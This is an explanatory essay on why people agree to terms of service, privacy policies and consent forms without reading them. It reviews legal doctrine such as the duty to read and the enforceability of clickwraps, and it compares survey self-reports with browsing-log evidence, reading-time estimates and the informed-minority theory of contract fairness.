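# Agreeing without reading: evidence from terms of service and consent forms

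## What counts as reading before agreeing, and how it is measured

Most people agree to terms of service, privacy policies and consent forms without reading them. Legal scholars, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this habit with very different methods, and their figures are hard to compare, mostly because they measured different things.

One purchase shows the different things that can count as reading before agreeing. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla, a California resident, bought a discounted month with ClassPass, a company that sells access to gyms and fitness classes. The checkout page said in small gray print, "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy", with the two titles in blue as links. Below it was a button labeled "Redeem now", which Chabolla pressed. The first link led to a document whose second paragraph required private arbitration for all disputes and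 ruled out class actions. The details are on record because she later sued over the charges, and the case reached a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, as *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025).

A person in her position can do up to four things with the document. She can open it by clicking the link, read it, understand it, and refuse or object to it, for instance by leaving the page. Understanding it here would mean knowing that a billing dispute would go to an arbitrator. Pressing the button does not show whether she opened, read or understood the terms.

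A figure for one of these steps is a poor guide to the next. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six layouts. Parents had to scroll to the end to continue, so all of them opened the document. They then took a six-question quiz with a pass mark of 80% (five right answers). In the layout with the highest first-attempt pass rate, 41.7% of parents passed on their first try. Three of the layouts let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of the parents who failed the quiz in those layouts consented.

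That last figure shows that agreement can be nearly universal even when understanding is poor. However, the parents were only imagining that their child wanted the app, so they had little to lose by agreeing. The figure also doesn't show that understanding has no effect on consent, which would take a comparison with the parents who passed.

Reading and refusing seem just as loosely linked, though the evidence is weaker. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used records of the pages that software shoppers visited, and found that those who read the license bought equally often however one-sided it was. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) asked 500 people aged 50 and over to sign up for NameDrop, an invented social network. Those who refused its terms of service had spent no longer on them than those who accepted. But page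 visits and time spent cannot distinguish a careful reader from someone who opened the page and glanced at it. If careful readers were rare in both groups, these results mostly show how opening the terms, rather than reading them, relates to refusing.

### The documents and the button

Most of these documents are standard-form contracts, which one side writes in advance and offers to everyone on the same terms, without negotiation. NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print* gives renting a car and buying a movie ticket online as everyday examples. Terms of service are the standard-form contract for using a website or app. An end-user license agreement is the equivalent for software, and it began on paper. Contreras (2022) recounts in *Consumer and Online Licensing* that software companies in the 1980s put a license under the plastic wrapping of the box and treated tearing the plastic and using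 the program as acceptance.

A privacy policy states what data an organization collects and what it does with them. It is mainly a disclosure, but sign-up pages often ask users to agree to it along with the terms, as ClassPass did. A consent form, used in medicine and research, sets out what a treatment or study involves, and the patient or volunteer signs it.

Online, the usual substitute for a signature is the clickwrap, a button or box by which a user accepts a document, often without having to open it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch use the word in this broad sense. The Ninth Circuit uses it more narrowly, for terms displayed in a pop-up with a box to tick, which courts routinely enforce. A scrollwrap makes the user scroll through all the terms before accepting, and courts usually enforce that too. A browsewrap treats mere use of the site as acceptance, and courts consistently refuse to enforce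 it. ClassPass used a sign-in wrap, which falls between these and offers a link to the terms with a notice that some action will count as agreement. Such a contract can bind if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user's action unambiguously shows assent. Two of the three judges found that ClassPass had not met that test, and the third would have enforced the terms. They disagreed about notice and assent, and the case was not decided by whether the user, Chabolla, had read anything.

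### What a signature does in law

That is typical of contract law, where a signature generally binds a person who did not read the document. The classic English authority is *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), about an order form with a clause that excluded the company's liability. Lord Justice Scrutton held that a signature is binding unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, and that it is "wholly immaterial" whether the signer read the document. American lawyers call the rule the duty to read, which makes people responsible for the written terms of their contracts whether or not they read them (Benoliel and Becher, *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, 2019).

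Knapp (2024), in *Is There a “Duty to Read”?*, points out that the “duty to read” is technically a limit on the claims and defenses a person can raise after agreeing, rather than a duty. In practice, it works as a presumption that the person knowingly assented, which they can sometimes rebut.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has restated the rule for consumer contracts. Under its text, which Weise (2025) reproduces in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the “Totality of the Circumstances”*, a standard term becomes part of the contract if the consumer agreed to the transaction after reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable opportunity to review it, even if the consumer did not read it. The institute's own site, The ALI Adviser, describes consumers as informed about some core aspects of a deal but rarely about the standard terms.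 To protect consumers, courts can later strike out terms that are unfair and surprising.

In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the English Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a website must make customers scroll through its terms before they can accept. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court of Appeal Considers Incorporation of Terms Into Online Contracts*, the judges thought this would not make anyone more likely to read the small print and might drive customers away. The quiz scores of the parents studied by Ma and colleagues, who had all scrolled to the end, fit the judges' view that forced scrolling does not increase reading. However, the study had no group that was free to skip the scrolling, so it cannot show what effect scrolling had.

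Research and medicine use a different standard, informed consent, which means that a person agrees after being told the relevant facts and understanding them. For research, the US health department (HHS) lists three elements: disclosing the information, helping the volunteer understand it, and keeping the decision voluntary. The federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires a consent form to open with a concise account of the key information and to help the reader understand the reasons for and against taking part, rather than just list facts. The rule governs how researchers present the information but does not require them to test whether the volunteer understood it. Ma and colleagues use a stricter proposal, "demonstrably informed consent", under which whoever seeks consent should be able to show that the other person understood the terms that matter.

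The difference between the two standards also matters for the long reports of findings and recommendations that AI systems now write. Organizations ask a person to approve these reports and treat the approval as a check on their content. As in contract law, a signature can settle who is responsible for a report even if nobody read it. But approval can catch a mistake only if the signer understood the relevant passage and was willing to object. Studies of terms of service and consent forms provide indirect evidence of how often people meet those conditions.

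### Six measures and their biases

The simplest way to find out whether people read is to ask them. Their answers probably overstate how much they read, because many feel that they ought to read and few remember a sign-up from years ago. Participants in the survey by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch reported spending roughly 12 to 16 minutes on the policies of real platforms such as Facebook. On NameDrop, an invented network, they spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms of service, and those who opened the privacy policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it. People may take more care with a real network, but the difference in care would have to be large to explain a gap of about ten to one.

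Website logs record what people did, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011) used the clicks of 47,399 households across 81 online software retailers to see who viewed the license agreement. This gives an opening rate, the share of people who open a document they are free to skip. The opening rate is close to an upper limit on the share who read the document, because few people are likely to have read the same license elsewhere. Visit logs can't show how far below that limit the true reading rate is. The opening rate is also meaningless as a measure of reading where a site forces the document open.

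Time on page, the number of seconds a document stays on the screen, is also an upper limit on reading time, since a window can stay open during a phone call. Short times are therefore much more informative than long ones. Someone who spends four seconds on a long policy can't have read it, but someone who leaves it open for twenty minutes may not have read it either. Page design can also distort the figure. In three of their layouts, Ma and colleagues kept parents on every page or slide for at least five seconds, so that minimum time reflects the software more than the reader.

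Eye tracking comes closest to watching someone read. A camera records fixations (moments when the eyes rest on the text) and the jumps between them. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, quotes rough estimates of 200 to 250 milliseconds per fixation and seven or eight clearly seen letters each time, so skimming shows up as gaps between fixations. But someone can look at every word of an arbitration clause without learning what arbitration is. Participants also usually know about the camera and may read more than they would at home. The samples are often small, and unreliable figures from them can persist. One source of the much-repeated reading speed of 300 words per minute is a table of ten readers, apparently all undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

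Some researchers instead plant a clause in the document, such as an absurd term or a hidden instruction, and see who notices. This method needs no cameras and yields memorable results, but it is hard to decide what counts as noticing. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked participants afterward to describe any concerns about the policies, and counted a clause as missed if the participant did not mention it. This overestimates non-reading, because someone who saw the clause but took it for a joke, or didn't bother to type an answer, would count as having missed it. The method can also underestimate non-reading, because a skimmer may happen to land on the one odd sentence.

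Comprehension tests try to measure understanding directly, but their results depend heavily on how they are designed. Lucky guesses and prior knowledge raise scores, while having to answer from memory, as the parents did, lowers them. In most of the layouts that Ma and colleagues tried, the statements covered by the quiz were highlighted, so a parent could do well by reading only those. Of the parents who failed and took the quiz again, 66.4% improved, but by then they knew the questions and which ones they had got wrong. The researchers present the 80% threshold as a working criterion for one study and do not claim that it marks the point at which consent becomes informed.

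### Required reading time

To judge whether a time on page is short, one needs to know how long reading would take. The required reading time is the document's length divided by a normal reading speed:

$$\text{minutes required} = \frac{\text{words in the document}}{\text{words read per minute}}$$

The reading speed usually comes from Brysbaert, who pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Silent reading of English non-fiction averaged 238 words per minute, and most adults fell between 175 and 300.

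The NameDrop privacy policy has 7,727 words. Dividing that by reading speed gives a reading time of about 26 minutes at 300 words per minute, a little over 32 at the average of 238, and about 44 at 175. In seventy seconds, a person reading at the average speed would cover some 280 words, less than 4% of the text. By the same method, *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) puts the reading time for most platforms' terms at about 15 to 30 minutes.

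These estimates are probably too low for legal text. The participants in Brysbaert's studies were mostly university students, reading for comprehension or pleasure, often for only a minute or two. He left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text for facts, which are arguably closer to checking a contract. In one study, students read 248 words per minute and people from the wider community read 218. Older adults and people reading in a second language read even more slowly. The texts are also hard to read. Benoliel and Becher found that the sign-up agreements of 500 popular websites were, on average, about as difficult as academic journal articles.

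The shortest visits, though, were too short for reading the whole policy at any plausible speed. Brysbaert cites a review by the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that rate, the NameDrop policy would take nearly eight minutes to read.

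## Why people agree without reading

Half an hour is a long time to spend joining a social network, and the usual explanation for why people don't read the terms starts with the time it takes. Plaut and Bartlett (2011) note in *Blind Consent?* that legal scholars have mostly treated not reading as a rational choice, because people expect the burden of reading a contract to outweigh the benefit.

### The cost-benefit account

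Reading a contract brings a benefit only if it changes what the reader does. On this account, it pays when

$$c < p \times v$$

where *c* is the cost of reading, *p* is the chance of finding something that would change the decision, and *v* is what the change would be worth.

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average American wage, or $4.48, and an hour at work at twice the wage, or $35.86. A typical privacy policy took ten minutes to read, so reading one took up about 75 cents' worth of time at home, or about $6 worth at work.

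The benefit of reading is much harder to measure than the cost, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one music service in twenty has a renewal clause that will cost a customer $40, and that the service is worth $30 to her beyond its price. If she could strike out the clause, reading would be worth 5% of $40, or $2, which is well above the 75-cent cost of reading. But standard-form contracts almost never allow that, so she can only accept the whole contract or go without the service. Refusing a contract with the clause saves her $40 but loses her something worth $30, so she gains $10. Reading is therefore worth 5% of $10, or 50 cents, which is less than it costs. If the clause cost her $25 instead, she would accept the contract even after reading it, so reading would be worth nothing.

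This assumes she would recognize the clause when she saw it. If she had only a 50% chance of recognizing it, the benefit would halve.

A rival service with better terms would change the result, because she could refuse the first contract and lose very little. Reading the rival's terms would cost her another 75 cents, though. But Khong points out in *The Clicking without Reading Problem* that websites and software products are rarely close substitutes. Social networks are an extreme case, since people join the one their friends already use. Someone who dislikes Facebook's terms gains little by moving to another network alone.

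The account's weak point is that people have to guess *p*. Khong describes Kelhem Salter, who booked a flight through a travel website in 2005 without reading the terms. The terms included consent to promotional text messages, and Salter's phone company charged £1.28 for each one. Reading them would probably have been worthwhile, but Salter had no way to know that beforehand. Khong also suggests that people underestimate *p* because they rarely hear of anyone badly harmed by a contract. A decision not to read can make sense given what a person believes, even though the belief is wrong.

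### How much there is to read

The best-known estimate of the total cost began as a student's question. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, recounts that McDonald asked Cranor what would happen if everybody read the privacy policies of all the websites they visited. Cranor's first answer was "Don't be ridiculous". They then worked it out:

$$1{,}462 \text{ sites a year} \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 244 \text{ hours a year}$$

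Reading the policies would have taken about 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. The plausible range was 181 to 304 hours a year. Skimming would still have taken 154 hours a year, based on a test in which McDonald and Cranor had 212 people look up facts in a policy online. Finding the first basic fact typically took them 6.3 minutes.

The 244-hour estimate describes the web of 2008, and its least certain input is the number of sites a person visits in a year. McDonald and Cranor had no yearly count, so they scaled up monthly figures and subtracted a quarter to a third for repeat visits. The estimate also covers every policy on every site a person visits. Reading only the policies she clicks to accept would take much less time, because most visits don't involve signing up for anything.

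Policies have since become longer. For *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) collected 56,416 distinct privacy policies from 2,181 websites, dating from 1996 to 2021. The average length was 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. By then the average policy took 17 minutes to read, and Microsoft's, the longest, took 152. Wagner estimates that reading the policies of all the sites a person visits would take more than 400 hours a year. This estimate uses the 2008 figure for the number of sites, so the increase comes entirely from longer policies.

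Privacy law probably accounts for part of the growth. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Between March and June of that year, policies that mention the GDPR grew by 928 words on average, while the others grew by 159. Wagner found a similar pattern around California's privacy law in 2020. Legislators wanted companies to tell people more, and one result was that policies took longer to read.

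Obar (2022), in *Unpacking ‘the Biggest Lie on the Internet’*, measured the combined length of the terms of service and privacy policies of 70 digital services. Reading both would take at least an hour for 57 of the services and at least two hours for 34. The longest set, from the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, had 123,049 words and would take 10.2 hours to read.

*Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* gives much lower figures for 13 platforms, from 2,055 words for Mastodon to about 7,400 for Reddit and TikTok, but it covers only the terms of service. Obar's totals are closer to what a new user accepts when a sign-up page asks for agreement to both documents.

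### What readability scores measure and miss

Time is only part of the cost, since some texts take more effort per word. Researchers usually estimate this with a readability formula. The most common is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. Text scoring above 60 counts as plain English, and text scoring below 30 is suitable for university graduates. In Wagner's collection, the average fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, and only 6.7% of the privacy policies from 2021 scored above 45.

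The formula has two inputs, sentence length and word length. A writer who cut the average sentence from 27 words to 15 and changed nothing else would gain 12 points. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score. The sentence "You waive all claims" scores about 118, which rates it easier than the easiest schoolbook, but a reader who doesn't know what it means to waive a claim won't understand it.

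Different formulas also give different results for the same text. YouTube's terms suit a child in middle school by one measure in the 2026 analysis (5.3) but require a college education by another (17.9). WhatsApp scores 42.5 on the first measure, which makes no sense as a school grade. Some of the difference is by design, because Flesch's formula is set to the level of readers who can answer 75% of the questions in a comprehension test, while SMOG, another common formula, is set to the level of readers who can answer all of them. Wagner found that even different programs for computing the same score produced different values.

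Readability formulas do not measure vagueness. The 2026 analysis counted words such as "may", "some" and "certain", which leave open what a company will do. They made up 2.9% of Pinterest's terms and 7.2% of LinkedIn's. Most such words are short, so they tend to improve a readability score while making it harder for people to know what they are agreeing to.

Readability scores are a rough guide to how hard a text's sentences are to read. They can't show how much a given person would understand, or whether difficulty is why people don't read the text.

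### What non-readers believe

Plaut and Bartlett showed 182 undergraduates at a public university in the southeastern United States a printout of the iTunes terms and asked what they usually did with such agreements. About 80% said that they didn't read them at all or didn't "really read anything", and these 147 students then explained why in their own words. They could give several reasons, so the shares for each reason add up to more than 100%.

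| Reason for not reading | Share of non-readers |
|---|---|
| Too long and time-consuming | 31.3% |
| All say the same thing | 29.9% |
| No choice but to accept | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant to me | 19.0% |
| Don't care | 19.0% |
| Trust in the company's reputation | 12.9% |
| Incomprehensible | 6.8% |
| Generally fair | 4.1% |
| Not enforceable | 0.7% |

Most of this fits the cost-benefit account. Longer documents take more time and effort to read, and the next three beliefs make people expect less benefit from reading. Few students mentioned difficult language, but students probably cope with it better than most people, and someone who never starts reading won't find out how hard the text is.

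Many of the students did not know what these agreements typically say, so the belief that they all say the same thing was not a good reason to skip reading them. Students who used iTunes answered an average of two out of six questions about its terms correctly, and the self-described readers did no better. Of all the students, 61% said that such agreements do not allow a company to collect and share information about its users, although such permissions are common.

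People's explanations of their own habits aren't strong evidence of what causes those habits, so in a second study Plaut and Bartlett tried to change the beliefs to see the effect. They recruited 257 students to test what they described as a new music website, and analyzed data from 240. Just before the terms appeared, each student saw one of six notes. One simply asked the student to read the terms carefully, and the other five added something meant to change a belief about the terms. About half of the students then got a near copy of the iTunes terms in a small scrolling window, and the rest got a bullet-point summary with a link to the full text.

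With the long version and the plain note, students spent an average of 35 seconds on the terms. A note that the terms were "not the usual yada, yada" raised this to 101 seconds. Students told they could modify the terms spent 66 seconds, and those told that the terms set out important rights spent 60. All three increases were statistically significant after Plaut and Bartlett adjusted for differences between the students. Telling students that over 80% of users read the terms carefully had no significant effect, and neither did telling them that Google owned the site.

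People seem to read more when they expect to learn something or to have a choice, as the cost-benefit account predicts. I would not rely on the exact reading times, because each group had about 20 students and times varied enormously within groups.

Even in 101 seconds, a person reading at average speed can read only about 400 words. The phrase "yada, yada" may also have drawn attention just because it is so odd on a sign-up page.

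Extra time with the long version barely improved understanding. On a quiz where guessing would earn about 43%, students with the long version averaged 57% and students with the summary averaged 69%. Thirteen students refused the terms, and in interviews they objected mainly to the sharing of their private information. Ten of the thirteen had seen the summary, but with so few refusals, this only suggests a link between seeing the summary and refusing.

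### Habit, trust and resignation

Other explanations don't assume that people weigh anything up at each sign-up. Someone who has clicked "I agree" hundreds of times without harm may do it again out of habit. Plaut and Bartlett expected students who saw more of these agreements to read less, but found no such relationship. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about paying attention to the present moment didn't read more either. These results are only weak evidence against habit, because nearly all the students had seen plenty of agreements and people are bad at reporting what they do automatically. A field experiment on real users is a better test.

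The evidence is mixed on whether people trust the company instead of reading. Students who did some reading mentioned the company's reputation more often (38%) than those who did none (13%), and more trusting students were no less likely to read. Perhaps people who care about contracts check both the company and the text. People may also skip reading because they trust the law to protect them. Non-readers rated the chance that a court would enforce such an agreement against them lower than readers did (3.8 against 4.5 on a six-point scale), although almost none of them gave this as a reason for not reading.

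A resigned person, unlike an indifferent one, minds the terms but sees no point in reading what she can't change. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar described non-reading as "a preference not to care". Plaut and Bartlett disagree, and their best evidence comes from the students who could modify the terms. These students read for longer, an effect that came mainly from those who usually don't read, and none refused the contract. Nine modified it, five of them to stop the site from sharing their data. So at least some non-readers had preferences about the terms and acted on them once they could.

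### The informed minority

A customer who trusts a company's terms may in effect be relying on other customers to check them. Schwartz and Wilde set out the standard version of this argument in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). If enough customers compare offers and refuse bad ones, firms have to compete for them. A firm that can't tell these customers from the rest will offer everyone the same deal, so the informed minority protects people who never check.

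The theory holds only if firms compete rather than collude, and if it is too expensive for them to identify the customers who check and write those customers a separate contract. Enough customers must also check, and they must want roughly what the others want.

Schwartz and Wilde illustrate "enough" with a market for electric clothes dryers. Each dryer costs a firm $200 to supply. The competitive price is $400, because every sale must also contribute $200 to fixed costs such as rent, and buyers would pay at most $500. A firm that raises its price to $500 earns $300 per dryer instead of $200, but it loses every buyer who compares prices at more than one store. If those buyers make up a share *X* of the market, the increase fails to pay as long as $300 \times (1 - X)$ is no more than $200, which means

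$$X \geq 1 - \frac{200}{300} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Surveys at the time suggested that at least 35% of people who bought such goods visited two or more stores, so the market would have passed the test.

The one-third threshold follows from the numbers in the example, though later writers sometimes treat it as general. If buyers would pay up to $700, the same calculation gives 60%. The example is also about prices, which are far easier to compare than contract terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, note that Schwartz and Wilde expected fewer people to shop for terms than for price.

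The theory has nevertheless been influential. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a license that came inside a software box, and Judge Easterbrook wrote that consumers are protected by competition among vendors rather than by judges rewriting contracts. When Bakos and colleagues checked the browsing records of software shoppers, they found that far too few of them read the licenses for the theory to work in that market. They add that firms might still offer fair terms to protect their reputations.

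Khong describes a deeper problem of free-riding. If an informed minority keeps contracts fair, each member has little to gain from reading the next one. In the cost-benefit account, *p* falls, so the minority shrinks and bad terms can return. Schwartz and Wilde avoid this problem for prices by assuming that some people always visit several stores, for instance because they enjoy shopping or are already in the shopping district. A similar assumption is less plausible for contract terms, since few people are likely to read arbitration clauses for enjoyment.

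### Whether unread agreement is consent

Even if it is reasonable to agree without reading, the person may not have consented to the terms. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought that she had, in a limited sense. In his view, a customer specifically agrees to the type of deal and to the few terms she discussed, such as the price. She gives "blanket assent" to the other terms on the form, as long as they are not unreasonable.

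Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), argue that this approach suits online contracts as well as paper ones. They pair it with two existing safeguards, which let courts refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair (the doctrine of unconscionability) or that defeat a customer's reasonable expectations.

Some critics want more than blanket assent. In *Beyond Unconscionability*, Warkentine argues that courts should ask whether the customer knowingly assented to a term that nobody bargained over. Robin Kar and Margaret Radin go further and call much boilerplate "pseudo-contract". In *Boilerplate and contractual language*, Butler (2023) contrasts their critique with Llewellyn's view. A strict test of knowledge would leave few standard terms in force, given how little Plaut and Bartlett's students knew. But the same results also count against blanket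 assent. If 61% of students think that these agreements don't permit data sharing, it is hard to treat their click as acceptance of it.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against making companies disclose more. They say that people mostly don't read disclosures or can't use them, and that each new requirement adds to what is already too much to read. The growth of privacy policies after the GDPR supports the second point. Bakos and colleagues also doubt that disclosure alone would produce enough readers to influence sellers. Plaut and Bartlett are more hopeful about short summaries, which raised quiz scores in their study. Later experiments have tested shorter documents more directly.

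If most people won't read terms in any format, the case for letting them rely on unread terms depends on someone else checking those terms. Courts do some of this, but only after a dispute, and Plaut and Bartlett note that courts rarely strike out terms as unconscionable. Public authorities also do some, as when New York State sued the maker of McAfee antivirus software over a license that banned customers from publishing reviews without permission.

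Occasionally one attentive reader can alert everyone else. When Facebook changed its terms to keep its rights over users' posts even after deletion, hardly anyone seems to have noticed until a consumer blog publicized the change. More than 38,000 users then joined a protest group. The blog could warn other users because the terms were public and the same for everyone. When a document circulates only among the people who have to sign it, relying on others to read it is reasonable only if at least one of them has.

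## What people say they read and what website logs show

People report reading these documents much more often than website logs show. In surveys, between 5% and about 20% of people describe themselves as regular or thorough readers, but in the browsing records of software shoppers, only one or two people in a thousand opened the license at all.

### What people say

The most useful recent survey comes from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, because it distinguished thorough reading from skimming. In October 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 2,149 British users of social media and video-sharing platforms what they usually do when they sign up. Ofcom's *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* (2024) reports that only 8% said they try to read the terms fully, about a third said they scan them for key points, and 52% said they agree without trying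 to open them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Increasing engagement with Terms and Conditions* (2024), a report for Ofcom, gives a combined figure of 39% for the readers and skimmers.

Of Ofcom's respondents who don't open the terms, 65% said the terms would take too long to read, 45% said they find them overwhelming and 28% said they are just not interested. Plaut and Bartlett's students mentioned length far less often, perhaps because they had to think of their own reasons, while Ofcom's respondents chose from a list.

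The latest large American survey covered 5,101 adults in May 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Key findings about Americans and data privacy* (2023), 56% always, almost always or often click "agree" without reading privacy policies. Another 22% do so sometimes, and 18% rarely or never. In the full report (Pew Research Center, 2023), 69% regard privacy policies as just something to get past, while 27% regard them as a meaningful part of deciding whether to use a product. Younger people say they skip policies more often (72% of adults under 30, against 39% of those 65 and older). So do graduates (68%, against 45% of people who have at most a high school diploma).

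PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026) reports a newer but weaker figure from a survey of 1,000 adults by WhistleOut, a commercial comparison site.

Few Americans say they always read privacy policies. In *The Culnan-Milne Survey on Consumers & Online Privacy Notices* (2001), 5% of 2,468 American internet users said they always read websites' privacy notices. In 2019, 9% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they always read a privacy policy before agreeing to it (*Americans and Privacy*).

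| Survey | Most careful answer | Least careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | 5% always read | 17% never read |
| United States, 2019 | 9% always read | 36% never read |
| United States, 2023 | 18% rarely or never agree without reading | 56% often or always agree without reading |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | 8% try to read thoroughly | 52% agree without trying to open the terms |

The share of Americans who say they never read online notices or policies doubled between 2001 and 2019, but this may not be a real change. The 2001 question was about notices posted on websites, which most visitors could ignore, while the 2019 question was about policies people had to accept.

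### Why self-reports run high

Part of the problem is that people count partial reading as reading. In the 2019 survey, 60% of adults said they read privacy policies at least sometimes. When Pew Research Center asked these people how they read, most said they glance over the policy or stop partway. Only 13% of all adults said they read policies all the way through. Ofcom's *Online platform terms & conditions (T&Cs) and content controls* (2024) shows that the most careful option in the British survey was also loosely worded: "try to read them as thoroughly as possible". Someone who meant to read the terms but gave up after a page could honestly choose it.

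People also know which answer sounds responsible. In a poll reported in Axios' *Privacy policies are read by an aging few* (2019), 87% said it was important to understand a company's privacy policy before signing up, and 56% said they always or usually accept it without reading. Bakos and colleagues suspect that surveys greatly overstate reading because they put people on the spot. In two student surveys they cite, the answers varied widely with the question. In one, 4% of the law students who shopped online said they generally read standard-form contracts. In the other, 60% of students said they skim a contract or read parts of it before entering a transaction.

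Survey companies may push the figures up further when they clean their data. YouGov removed people who finished the Ofcom survey in less than about a quarter of the median time. That is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but people who rush through a survey probably rush through terms of service too.

A trial for Ofcom gives a rough idea of the gap between what people say and what they do. The Behavioural Insights Team had 3,515 British adults sign up to WeConnect, a mock social media platform whose sign-up page linked to its community guidelines. Only 2.5% clicked the link, while 39% in the survey said they read or skim the terms when they join a platform.

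Exaggeration probably doesn't explain all of that gap. The trial participants had no plans to keep using WeConnect, and the link led to the rules on what users may post rather than to the full terms. Of those who never opened the guidelines, 32% said they hadn't seen the link. Still, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found a gap in the same direction between older adults' claimed and measured reading times.

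The same contrast appeared in the early days of online shopping. CircleID compares a November 2001 survey, in which 3% of people said they read privacy policies carefully, with a *New York Times* report that 0.3% of Yahoo's users had read its policy in one month. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because most of Yahoo's users in any month had joined earlier and had no particular reason to look at the policy.

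People have much less reason to lie about not reading than about reading, so the surveys are more useful for estimating the minimum share of people who don't read. They suggest that at least half of adults routinely agree to these documents without reading them, but they don't reliably show how many of the rest read anything.

### What browsing records show

The best evidence on that question is a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen. In the version published in 2014, they followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the end-user license agreement. They found the same result in a 2009 draft with a smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. The detailed counts below come from the draft.

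Bakos and colleagues used January 2007 records from a research company that had recruited a panel of American households. The households had agreed to install a program that recorded every web page they visited and how long they spent there. The researchers chose 56 companies that sold software and 10 that gave it away, all of which posted their licenses where visitors could read them before buying. They searched the sites for every license page and found 240 on the sellers' sites alone.

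The researchers had to decide who counted as a shopper, since many visitors to a software company's site only want a manual or help with a program they already own. Their loosest definition included anyone who viewed at least two pages on a company's site, the next required five pages, and the strictest included only people who began to check out. They counted anyone who had a license page open for at least one second as a reader, which is very generous because it includes people who clicked the link by accident.

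The table gives the results for retailers, with all of a person's visits to one company during the month combined into one.

| Definition of a shopper | Shoppers | Opened a license | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least two pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
| Viewed at least five pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Began to check out | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

The definition makes little practical difference. The highest rate is based on six people, so the true figure could by chance be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.4%, but even 0.4% is tiny and far below what people report. In the 2001 survey by Culnan and Milne, 78% of those who ever read privacy notices agreed that they usually do so when buying something from a website with a credit card. A license is a different document, but it's hard to believe that people who read privacy notices so reliably would almost never glance at a license.

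Most people who opened a license can't have read much of it. Half of the visits to retailers' license pages lasted 29 seconds or less. The average license had 2,277 words, which would take between nine and ten minutes to read at average speed. At that speed, a person would read about 115 words in 29 seconds, or 5% of the text.

Bakos and colleagues looked at visits to 25 popular websites that might discuss licenses, including Consumer Reports and Wired, to see whether shoppers were learning about the terms there. About 16% of shoppers visited at least one of these sites during the month, but the researchers found only three visits to anything about licenses in 148,552 browsing sessions, and one of those was to a joke license.

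### Who opens the license

Visitors to companies that gave software away opened licenses at rates of 0.38% to 0.63% over the month, more often than visitors to retailers, possibly because people suspect a catch when a program is free. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licenses of companies with lower revenue. They may rely on the reputations of big firms, though that wouldn't explain why they were also more likely to open the licenses of publicly traded companies.

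Both patterns are only suggestive because they rest on fewer than a hundred openings in total. They roughly fit the cost-benefit account, since people seem to look more when they have more reason to worry. The differences are also very small in absolute terms. Even at the highest rate for free software, more than 99% of visitors never opened the license.

The browsing records conflict with surveys on income. In 2019, 68% of Americans with household incomes of $30,000 or less told Pew Research Center that they ever read privacy policies, compared with 52% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more. In the browsing records, richer households were, if anything, slightly more likely to open a license, although the effect was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. The documents and years differ, so this isn't a direct test, but some groups may overstate their reading more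 than others, which would make surveys unreliable even for comparing groups.

Older people say they read more, and website logs show that older shoppers did open licenses slightly more often.

### What a seller stands to lose

Opening rates this low matter for the informed-minority theory, the idea that a few careful readers keep contracts fair for everyone. A few readers are enough if good terms are cheap to offer, so Bakos and colleagues estimated what one good term would cost.

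The researchers chose maintenance and support, in which the seller fixes faults and helps the customer for a period after the sale. Many companies sold this separately, so its price was visible. Across 520 products, a year of support cost an average of 26% of the software's price, with a median of 20%. The researchers took 20% as a reasonable estimate of the seller's cost, because the price of support includes some profit.

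Suppose that a program costs almost nothing to copy. A seller who includes support keeps 80% of the price on every sale. A seller who leaves it out keeps the full price, but loses customers who read the license and object. If everyone who reads the license walks away, and readers make up a share *X* of customers, then including support pays only when

$$0.8 \geq 1 - X, \quad \text{or} \quad X \geq 0.2$$

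The seller would do better to lose every customer who reads the license than to give everyone support, unless at least a fifth of customers read it. A fifth is about 200 times the share who opened it.

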